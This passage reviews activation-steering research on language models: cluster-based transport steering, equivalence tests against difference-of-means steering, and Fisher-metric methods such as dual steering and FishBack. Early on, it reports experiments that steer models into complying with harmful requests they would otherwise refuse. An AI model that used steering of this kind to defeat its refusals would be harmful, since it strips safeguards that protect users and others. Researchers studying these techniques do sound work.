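3. Give each source cluster a displacement, which runs from its centre to the average of the target centres that the plan sends it to.
4. Move each new activation by a weighted mixture of these displacements, with more weight on the nearest clusters.

Suppose the toxic activations form two equal clusters centred at (0, 0) and (10, 0), and the harmless ones form two equal clusters centred at (0, 2) and (10, −2). Both sets have mean (5, 0), so the difference of means is zero. A sharp transport plan pairs each toxic cluster with the nearest harmless one, so it moves activations near the left toxic cluster by (0, 2) and those near the right one by (0, −2).

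Abdullaev and colleagues first tested CHaRS on making models comply with harmful requests they would normally refuse. It succeeded more often than difference-of-means steering on all seven models, by 1 to 7 percentage points, or one to seven extra requests out of 104. The result for Qwen2.5-3B is also the best from a range of cluster counts that showed no clear trend, and difference-of-means steering has no cluster count to tune.

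Another experiment on Qwen2.5-7B compared the transport plan with simpler ways of pairing clusters. With the number of clusters tuned for each method, the transport plan succeeded on 95.2% of requests and pairing each cluster with its nearest neighbour succeeded on 94.2%, a difference of one request. Using a single cluster, which is the plain shift, succeeded on 91.3%.

The toxicity experiments compared CHaRS only with Linear-AcT. Toxic continuations fell from 0.67% to 0.53% on Gemma2-2B, from 1.93% to 1.23% on Llama3-8B and from 1.80% to 1.03% on Qwen2.5-7B. On all three models, perplexity was slightly higher and exam accuracy slightly lower than with Linear-AcT. Giving every cluster its own variance in each coordinate did not help, possibly because there was too little data to estimate the variances.

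### The displacements average to the difference of means

In *One Vector or Many?* (October 2026), Makarov asked how much of CHaRS still amounts to the difference of means. Makarov began by noting that the average of the cluster displacements, weighted by each cluster's share of the source activations, exactly equals the difference of means for any transport plan.

Each source cluster's displacement is the average destination of its mass minus the cluster's centre. The mass-weighted average of the centres is the mean of the source set. The mass-weighted average of the destinations is the mean of the target set, because every valid plan delivers to each target cluster exactly its share of the mass. The average displacement is therefore the target mean minus the source mean.

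In the two-cluster example, the displacements (0, 2) and (0, −2) average to zero. If a large entropy term blurs the plan completely, each toxic cluster moves to the overall harmless mean, (5, 0), and the displacements become (5, 0) and (−5, 0), which also average to zero.

So a token gets a push different from the difference of means only if its weights on the clusters differ from the cluster sizes. In the released CHaRS code, a cluster's weight is its size times exp(−*d*²/(σ*h*)), where *d* is the token's distance from the cluster's centre, *h* is the median of the squared distances and σ is the bandwidth. A token at (0, 30) is far from both toxic centres, with squared distances of 900 and 1,000. The code takes the smaller of two values as their median, so *h* is 900. With σ = 1, the default, the weights are 0.53 and 0.47, and the push is only 0.11 upwards instead of 2. With σ = 0.1, the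 weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and the push is 1.0.

Roughly the same is true of real tokens. For toxicity, the code clusters activations averaged over whole texts, and these averages lie close together and far from any single token. Makarov found that, for the typical token, the largest distance factor was only 1.11 to 1.29 times the smallest, and the average push differed from the difference of means by less than 3% of its length.

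#### Eight equivalence tests

To see whether CHaRS still steers differently, Makarov ran the original CHaRS code on Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B, steering every layer, and compared it with Mean-AcT. Each model continued 3,000 prompts at two strengths, and testing both toxicity and perplexity gave eight comparisons. An ordinary significance test can't show that two methods are the same, so Makarov used equivalence tests. Two methods pass as equivalent only if the whole 90% interval for their relative difference fits inside a margin chosen beforehand, which was 10% for toxicity and 2% for perplexity.

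All eight tests showed equivalence. The estimated differences in toxicity ranged from −1.6% to +3.1%, and no perplexity interval went beyond 1%. The tests had enough power to detect a 21% advantage for CHaRS over Mean-AcT, which is the advantage CHaRS had reported over Linear-AcT on Gemma2-2B.

Both models in these tests are small, the continuations were at most 50 tokens long, and each method was fitted only once. The tests also don't cover the larger gains reported for Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, or the experiments on refusals.

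#### A token-level map that does better

The identity also shows how to build a clustered map that can differ from a plain shift. Makarov fitted one to about 30,000 single-token activations per set, using 32 clusters, a sharp transport plan and σ = 0.1, and applied it at one layer. At strength 3, toxicity was 37–39% lower than with difference-of-means steering on Gemma and 51–61% lower on Granite, across three random initializations of the clustering.

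The shift alone removed most of the toxicity. On Gemma, 50 of 3,000 continuations were still toxic with the shift and 26 with the token-level map. On Granite, the numbers were 128 and 30. At the same strength, the map made the text somewhat less fluent than the shift did. But to remove as much toxicity as the map, the shift needed a strength of about 3.7 on Gemma and 4.4 on Granite, and its text was then less fluent than the map's. The map also removed more toxicity than the shift when the models' weights were compressed to eight or four bits.

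The gain on Granite also appeared with two other classifiers. On Gemma, one of them showed a 9% reduction at strength 3 and the other showed no significant difference. The main classifier was trained on the same collection of comments that Makarov used to fit the maps, so part of Gemma's gain may be specific to that classifier.

The result is sensitive to the entropy term. With the stronger smoothing used in the CHaRS code and everything else unchanged, the token-level map reduced the text to repeated fragments at strength 3. Makarov suggests, but did not test, that the blurred plan pushes tokens in directions unrelated to toxicity. In the two-cluster example, such a plan moves a token near the left cluster 5 units to the right, towards the overall mean.

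#### Where the gain comes from

A control experiment casts doubt on the obvious explanation, that different tokens need different pushes. The control map used the same clusters and the same transport plan, but it left out the cluster sizes and set σ = 10, which gives every cluster nearly the same weight. Every token therefore gets almost the same push. That push is an unweighted average of the displacements, so it isn't the difference of means when the clusters have unequal sizes.

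The table gives each map's toxicity relative to difference-of-means steering at the same strength.

| Map | Strength | Gemma-2-2B | Granite-3.1-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHaRS defaults | 2 | +5% | +1% |
| | 3 | +2% | +1% |
| Token-level map | 2 | −16% | −29% |
| | 3 | −39% | −61% |
| Nearly constant control | 2 | −22% | −14% |
| | 3 | −30% | −29% |

A nearly constant vector thus produced much of the gain. The control's vector was 4–10% longer than the difference of means, measured along that difference, and pointed slightly away from it. On Gemma, the token-level map was not significantly better than the control at either strength. On Granite, it beat the control, lowering toxicity at strength 3 by a further 32% of the shift's toxicity. But the two maps differ in both the bandwidth and the use of cluster sizes, so that gap doesn't isolate the effect of treating tokens differently.

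The token-level map pushed words typical of toxic comments only 1–6% harder along the difference of means than plain steering does, and it pushed function words and punctuation 11–17% less hard. It also gave each token its own push perpendicular to that direction, about a third as long as the difference of means.

Two simple experiments would help narrow down the source of the gain. If steering with a single vector equal to the token-level map's average shift did equally well, the gain would come from a better direction. Pairing the same clusters at random or by nearest neighbour would show whether the transport plan matters. Makarov ran neither experiment, and chose the maps' settings partly from pilot runs on the same prompts used for the final results.

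## Steering with the Fisher metric of the model's output

A transport map picks the shortest move in activation space, but someone steering a model usually cares more about the text it writes. For example, if a model is about to write "run" and we want "runs", we want to raise the chance of "runs" without changing the rest of the prediction. So among the changes to an activation that raise a concept by a given amount, we want the one that changes the prediction least.

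### The least-disturbance direction

A small change δ in the activation changes the next-token distribution by a KL divergence of about ½ δᵀ*G*δ, where *G* is the pullback Fisher metric. We measure the concept with a score, such as the output of a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates. If *q* is the gradient of the score, a small change δ raises the score by *q*·δ. To raise the score by ρ while changing the next-token distribution as little as possible, we minimise ½ δᵀ*G*δ subject to *q*·δ = ρ.

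To solve it with a Lagrange multiplier ν, subtract ν(*q*·δ − ρ) from the cost and set the derivative with respect to δ to zero. This gives *G*δ = ν*q*, so δ = ν*G*⁻¹*q*. Choosing ν to satisfy the constraint gives

δ = ρ *G*⁻¹*q* / (*q*ᵀ*G*⁻¹*q*),

with a cost of ρ²/(2*q*ᵀ*G*⁻¹*q*). If *G* is the identity matrix, the solution is a step along *q* itself.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, and *G* has the value 9 in the horizontal direction and 1 in the vertical direction. The score rises equally fast in both, so *q* = (1, 1), and we want to raise it by 0.1. The plain step along *q* is (0.05, 0.05), which disturbs the prediction by ½(9 × 0.0025 + 0.0025) = 0.0125. The least-disturbance step is (0.01, 0.09), which disturbs it by ½(9 × 0.0001 + 0.0081) = 0.0045. This step is 28% longer than the plain step but disturbs the prediction 2.8 times less, because it moves mostly in the vertical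 direction, to which the output is less sensitive.

Wang and colleagues, who built the steering method FishBack on this formula, prove that the plain step changes the output, as measured by *G*, at most (1 + κ)²/(4κ) times as much as the best step, where κ is the ratio of *G*'s largest eigenvalue to its smallest. For κ = 9 this limit is 2.8, so the example is the worst case for the plain step. If the score depended only on the horizontal coordinate, *q* would be (1, 0) and the two steps would be the same. The gain is therefore large only when *G*'s eigenvalues differ widely and *q* has components along eigenvectors with different eigenvalues.

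The formula fails if some direction has no effect on the prediction. If the vertical value of *G* were 0 instead of 1, the solution with the smallest Fisher distance would move the activation only vertically, which would raise the probe's score without changing any word's probability.

### Dual steering at the last layer

Park and colleagues solved the problem exactly for the last layer, where *G* is the covariance *H* of the unembedding vectors. They assume a linear probe β whose output, plus a constant, gives the log-odds of the concept. The usual approach adds a multiple of β to the activation. They call this a type mismatch, because a probe maps an activation to a number and is not a displacement of the activation. The probe and the displacement coincide only if the geometry is Euclidean.

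Each final activation can also be described by the average unembedding vector under the distribution it produces. Dual steering adds a multiple of β to that average, then finds the activation that produces the new average.

The proof uses the gradient of the KL divergence from the original prediction with respect to the activation, which equals the current average unembedding vector minus the original one. At the activation with the least divergence for a given probe score, this gradient must have no component in any direction that leaves the score unchanged, so the difference between the two averages must be parallel to β. For a small step Δ, the average changes by *H*Δ, so Δ is proportional to *H*⁻¹β, as before. But the difference between the averages is parallel to β for steps of any size, as long as a minimum exists.

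For example, suppose the vocabulary has three tokens: "father" with unembedding vector (0, 0), "mother" with (1, 0) and "friend" with (1, 1). The activation is (0, 0), so each token has probability 1/3. The probe for female over male is the vector for "mother" minus the vector for "father", which is (1, 0). We want "mother" to be three times as likely as "father".

| | Activation | "father" | "mother" | "friend" |
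|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | (0, 0) | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Adding the probe | (1.10, 0) | 14% | 43% | 43% |
| Dual steering | (1.10, −0.41) | 17% | 50% | 33% |

Adding the probe raises "friend" as much as "mother", because their vectors have the same first coordinate. Dual steering cancels this by changing the second coordinate, which does not affect the probe's output.

So far the proof covers the total change in the prediction, including the change we want. To show that dual steering also minimises the unwanted part, Park and colleagues assume that the distribution factorises. Every pair of counterpart words must have the same odds, so if "mother" is three times as likely as "father", "aunt" must be three times as likely as "uncle". The total divergence then splits into a term for the concept, which is the same for every activation with a given score, and a term for everything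 else. Real predictions rarely satisfy the factorisation assumption exactly. The probe must also be accurate for activations far from its training data, a requirement Park and colleagues call stringent.

*H* can be hard to invert when the model's prediction is confident. If nearly all the probability is on "father" and "uncle", the unembedding vectors of the likely words hardly vary from male to female, so *H* is nearly zero in that direction. The algorithm therefore solves (*H* + α*I*)*v* = β with a small α, here 0.005, takes a short step along *v*, and recomputes *H*. Where *H* is nearly zero, the α term pushes the model towards a less confident prediction, which makes it possible to steer along the concept's direction again.

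#### What the experiments found

Park and colleagues steered Gemma-3-4B, a language model, from a verb's base form to its "-s", "-ing" and past forms, and from English to French. They also steered MetaCLIP-2, which matches captions with images, from one concept to another, such as dog to cat. As the target concept became more likely, they measured the total probability of the counterpart pairs, the KL divergence of the off-target distribution, and changes in the ranking of off-target outputs.

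Both methods raised the target concept, and dual steering preserved the rest better on all three measures. In one example, Gemma was completing text that ended "what it costs US taxpayers to build and". Dual steering moved probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". Plain steering shifted much of that probability to the word "to" along the way.

How much dual steering improved on plain steering depended on the probe. For several concepts, plain steering along the usual difference of mean activations already kept the pairs' total probability steady, and in those cases it did well on the off-target divergence. Dual steering still kept the ranking of off-target outputs more stable. Plain steering failed most clearly with a different probe, the difference between average unembedding vectors, which is natural to add in dual steering but not to an activation. Part of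 dual steering's advantage therefore comes from testing plain steering with a vector that doesn't suit it.

### FishBack at earlier layers

Researchers usually steer at layers before the last one, a case that Park and colleagues left to future work. FishBack replaces *H* with *G* and the probe β with *q* = *J*ᵀβ, where *J* is the Jacobian of the layers between the steered layer and the last one. At the last layer, FishBack reduces to dual steering.

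Wang and colleagues tested FishBack on GPT-2 Small, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, using the same three verb changes as Park and colleagues. Each context was a piece of web text at a point where the model's three most likely next tokens were all verb forms from the pairs and had a combined probability of at least 0.7. Fewer than 1% of the texts met this condition.

To compare methods fairly, they matched the size of the intended effect:

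1. They steered each context until the inflected forms made up 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the probability on the verb pairs.
2. They searched between neighbouring steps to find the point where each method reached the target exactly.
3. At that point, they measured the KL divergence between the original and steered distributions over all other tokens, rescaled to add up to 1.
4. They compared two methods only on cases where both reached the target.

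The table shows each alternative's off-target divergence divided by FishBack's, so values above 1 favour FishBack. Each cell gives the median, the range of the middle half of cases, and the share of cases in which FishBack had the lower divergence. The results cover four layers of GPT-2 Small and the early and middle layers of the larger models. CAA is difference-of-means steering, ActAdd uses the difference between a single pair of prompts, and the next three methods fit a direction in other ways.

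| Compared with | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | 1.42 (0.81–3.03), 69% | 2.22 (0.88–5.66), 69% | 1.77 (0.94–5.19), 71% |
| ActAdd | 6.52 (2.32–30.89), 94% | 3.50 (1.63–10.98), 85% | 2.93 (1.38–8.47), 85% |
| ITI | 2.01 (1.11–5.59), 80% | 3.08 (1.05–7.91), 78% | 3.61 (1.37–9.44), 88% |
| ReFT | 2.67 (1.36–8.52), 87% | 2.20 (0.89–5.60), 71% | 1.93 (0.94–5.87), 70% |
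| Representation Surgery | 1.97 (1.16–4.99), 81% | 2.75 (1.06–7.07), 77% | 2.11 (1.00–5.72), 75% |
| Flat metric | 1.30 (1.03–1.82), 80% | 1.79 (0.90–5.13), 70% | 2.45 (1.38–4.84), 87% |
| Best baseline in each case | 1.25 (0.75–2.63), 64% | 1.64 (0.75–4.35), 64% | 1.49 (0.89–4.29), 67% |

FishBack had a better median than every alternative on every model, but the results varied widely. Plain difference-of-means steering disturbed the other tokens less than FishBack did in about three out of ten cases.

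The flat-metric row shows what *G* contributes, since that version runs the same procedure with steps along *q*. On GPT-2 Small, where Wang and colleagues could compute *G* exactly, using it gives a modest gain. The gain looks larger on Qwen3-8B, but that comparison leaves out most cases because the flat version reached only 23–36% of the targets, against 68–75% for FishBack. Wang and colleagues think the flat version advanced too slowly to reach the higher targets in the 30 steps allowed.

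They also tried the last-layer metric *H* unchanged at earlier layers, and the results show that the Jacobian matters. The median off-target divergence with *H* was 1.4 to 3.6 times FishBack's on GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-8B, and *H* hardly changed the direction of the plain step at the early and middle layers of the two larger models.

#### What the off-target measure leaves out

The off-target divergence doesn't count probability that moves between the verbs and the other tokens. In the example with "father", "mother" and "friend", only "friend" lies outside the pair, so its rescaled probability is always 1. The divergence would therefore be zero for both kinds of steering, although plain steering raised "friend" from 33% to 43%. It would also not detect a shift from "maintain" to "operate".

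Wang and colleagues argue that these omissions are minor because the concept tokens have a small share of the probability. But their rule for choosing contexts requires the verb forms to have at least 70% of it. The reported divergence therefore measures changes within the remaining 30% or less. The full off-target divergence that Park and colleagues used would be a better test.

#### The step that FishBack takes

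FishBack doesn't follow the formula exactly either. *G*⁻¹*q* can be nearly perpendicular to *q*, which makes progress towards the target very slow. Wang and colleagues therefore keep only the part of the solution perpendicular to *q* and add a fixed amount of *q*, so the step's cosine similarity with *q* is always 0.5 on the larger models and 0.3 on GPT-2 Small.

This can turn the step too far from *q*. In the two-dimensional example, the best step has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with *q*. Forcing it to 0.5 gives the step (−0.037, 0.137), which changes the output more than the plain step does (0.0154 versus 0.0125). On the larger models, the solved directions had median cosine similarities with *q* of 0.68 to 0.87, so FishBack's steps routinely turned farther from *q* than those directions did.

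Wang and colleagues say that three concepts are enough because they have proved that the flat step never changes the prediction less than the best step does. The proof doesn't cover the modified step, and it concerns the total change in the prediction, while they measured only part of that change. Their only evidence for the method they ran is therefore their experiments.

#### Late layers

FishBack's advantage mostly disappeared about three quarters of the way through the layers of the larger models. The table shows how many comparisons FishBack won by a statistically significant margin, out of all those with enough cases to test. Each comparison is between FishBack and one alternative on one concept.

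| Model | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 15 of 17 | 10 of 18 | 1 of 18 |
| Qwen3-8B | 15 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 2 of 18 |

GPT-2 Small showed the opposite trend, from 10 of 16 at layer 3 to 18 of 18 at layer 11.

Wang and colleagues attribute the loss of the advantage at late layers to *G* being less uneven there, which lowers the limit on the possible gain. But at Qwen's late layer, the largest of the 50 eigenvalues they kept was still about 2,900 times the smallest, which allows a gain of up to 725-fold, so the lower limit can't be what removed the advantage. They also found that the gain in a single case depended much more on the direction of *q* relative to *G* at late layers than at early ones, which fits their theory better.

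Overshooting may also contribute. The cosine similarity between the solved direction and *q* was highest in the late layers, at 0.82 and 0.87, so fixing it at 0.5 distorted the step most there. Steering the late layers with the unmodified direction would test this.

### Comparing models by their predictions

Picozzi applied the same geometry more widely, first to compare models. For each model, Picozzi computed a table of Fisher-Rao distances between its next-token distributions for 200 sentence openings. The rank correlation between two models' tables measures how closely they agree on which openings lead to similar predictions. This works even if the models have different vocabularies, sizes and designs.

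Across ten models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters, the average correlation was 0.88. The same comparison using cosine distances between activations gave 0.62 at the middle layer and 0.61 at the last. At least 98% of the agreement remained after controlling for similar wording or for a simple predictor based on short word sequences.

Models trained to predict text unsurprisingly agree more on predictions than on activations, because training constrains the predictions directly. In a more informative test, Picozzi trained transformers and two kinds of recurrent network on pairs of small artificial languages with known next-word probabilities and matching word frequencies. Changing the language recovered over 99% of the intended difference in the output geometry, while changing the type of network hardly affected the geometry, so the training data determined it in this setting.

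As the Pythia and OLMo models trained, their sentence completions became closer to people's. Larger Pythia models also came closer than smaller ones. Picozzi also used word-sequence statistics in the training data to predict when Pythia models would learn particular facts. In an artificial language, facts that a model could learn only from longer word sequences took about 4.3 times as many training steps to learn. These results concern how a model's predictions form and don't depend on steering with the metric.

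### Predicting the gain before steering

For steering, Picozzi added a small multiple of the identity matrix to *G* in the formula and compared the resulting step with the plain step along *q*. The formula predicts, with no fitted parameters, how many times more the plain step will disturb the output. Picozzi tested this prediction against 3,515 measurements across 11 models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, three objectives and three depths. The median ratio of measured to predicted values was 0.967.

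On average, the plain step caused 11.8 times as much off-target divergence as the Fisher step at a quarter of the model's depth, 11.1 times as much at half and 6.6 times as much at three quarters. The gain at three quarters contrasts with FishBack's results on the larger models. Picozzi's models were much smaller, but Picozzi's step also followed the formula directly, which makes it more plausible that overshooting caused FishBack's weak results in late layers.

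The prediction became less accurate as the steps grew, with the average ratio of measured to predicted advantage falling from 0.92 to 0.86 to 0.76 across the three step sizes. Recomputing *G* along the way helps. When both methods recomputed their directions after every short step, the Fisher path accumulated 11 to 127 times less KL divergence than the plain one. The largest increase in log-odds on these paths was 0.4, which would raise a 50% chance to about 60%.

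The metric also helped with larger changes. Picozzi edited 30 facts in GPT-2, raising the log-odds of each new answer by 5, which would take a 50% chance to above 99%. The plain edit disturbed other tokens 10.6 times as much as the Fisher edit. In two small instruction-tuned models, off-target divergence with the Fisher edit was 8 to 74 times lower for reducing sycophancy and 4 to 550 times lower for changing writing style, though each test used only 12 prompts.

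These gains are much larger than the 1.3 to 2.5 times that Wang and colleagues found over their flat version, and the reason is unclear. Step size alone can't explain the gap, given the editing result. The objectives, the off-target measures and FishBack's modified direction all differ.

*G* can also measure how much a sparse autoencoder feature matters. Picozzi switched off features in Pythia-410M 303 times and measured the change in the prediction. The estimate ½ δᵀ*G*δ had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the true change, compared with 0.896 for the feature's strength. This suggests that the approximation holds when features are switched off.

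### One vector for many prompts

Applying a fixed steering vector takes almost no compute, but FishBack has to approximate *G* for every input and then take 30 steering steps to change one next-token prediction. The Llama-3-8B experiments, including the comparisons, took 10.8 GPU-hours for 450 cases. That is about a minute and a half per case, which is far too slow for ordinary text generation.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists several possible problems with a fixed vector: the direction may be entangled with other features, different inputs may need different strengths, and the geometry of the activations may change with the context. The last problem is the reason to recompute *G* for every input.

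As a compromise, Picozzi calculated one vector with the Fisher metric and reused it without further calculation on eight new prompts, in four models with at most 1.5 billion parameters. The gradient came from four "donor" prompts, and the metric was averaged over four reference prompts whose text the vector should leave unchanged.

The average effect on the new prompts was in the intended direction in all 24 settings. For the same effect on the donor prompts, the plain vector caused 2.9 to 6.3 times as much KL divergence on the reference text as the Fisher vector did. Computing the Fisher metric from the donor prompts instead at least doubled the Fisher vector's KL divergence, so the choice of prompts used to compute the metric matters.

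However, the reference text consisted of continuations of the same four prompts that Picozzi used to build the metric, so the test doesn't show that the vector preserves text in general. The steering was also mild. It raised the log-odds on the donors by at most 0.2, which takes a 50% chance to 55%. Averaging the metric over a few hundred varied prompts, then measuring the disturbance on others, would show whether one Fisher vector can match the difference of means.

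### Broader objectives and longer text

Verb endings suit this method unusually well because they show up in the next token and each base form has an obvious counterpart. Politeness and honesty develop over many tokens and have no list of counterpart words.

Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, steered toward a higher reward instead of a concept. The reward could be a score for a good answer or working code. Their method adds a separate vector at each position of the answer, just before the logits. It samples several answers, scores them, and adjusts the vectors to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a Fisher penalty of ½ δᵀ*H*δ. They average *H* over answers from the unsteered model, so they need to calculate it only once.

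On four models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, the method had the highest average reward in six of seven combinations of model and task. The reward is measured on the best answer found during the whole search, so it reflects how well the search works as well as how well the steered model writes. The method's answers were about as diverse and coherent as those from sampling many answers and keeping the best.

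A next-token penalty leaves out the effect of a changed token on the text that follows, and so on all later predictions. Entesari and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed length of text, the missing part of the gradient shrinks with the square of the steering vectors' size, while the penalty's own gradient shrinks only in proportion to their size. The penalty is therefore accurate for weak steering, but the proof gives no guarantee for strong steering.

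Their vectors act after the last layer, so they affect later predictions only through the tokens the model chooses. The result therefore doesn't cover the effects that changing an earlier layer has on later tokens through attention. FishBack's tests cover only the next token, so they don't measure these effects either.

### Regularisation and natural activations

All of these steering methods except that of Entesari and colleagues need to invert the metric. The metric is nearly singular in practice, so they first add α times the identity matrix to it. As α grows, the solution moves from the least-disturbance step towards the plain step. In the two-dimensional example, the disturbance is 0.0045 with α = 0, 0.0047 with α = 1, and 0.0118 with α = 100, compared with 0.0125 for the plain step.

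The added term also brings back the dependence on activation coordinates that *G* was meant to remove. Wang and colleagues set α to the median eigenvalue of *G*, which makes the result independent of the overall scale of the activations. But stretching some coordinates more than others still changes the penalty that the identity matrix represents. Picozzi tested this by changing the coordinates and adding an identity matrix in the new ones. The resulting direction differed from the original by a median of 123% of its length. Transforming the added matrix along with the coordinates removed the difference, but researchers still have to choose the original matrix.

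A steered activation can be unnatural even if the next-token prediction barely changes. The least-disturbance step favours directions that the later layers barely respond to, so it can be longer than the plain step, which increases the risk of activating a hidden pathway. Wang and colleagues measured changes in the prediction, not distances from natural activations.

*Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) instead learns the geometry from samples of activations and steers along shortest paths in it. The method reliably reached the target class on all four tasks of an arithmetic benchmark. A learned geometry can keep the path near activations that the model produces, while *G* limits the effect on the output. An objective that adds the two would address both concerns, and the same Lagrange calculation would solve it for small steps.
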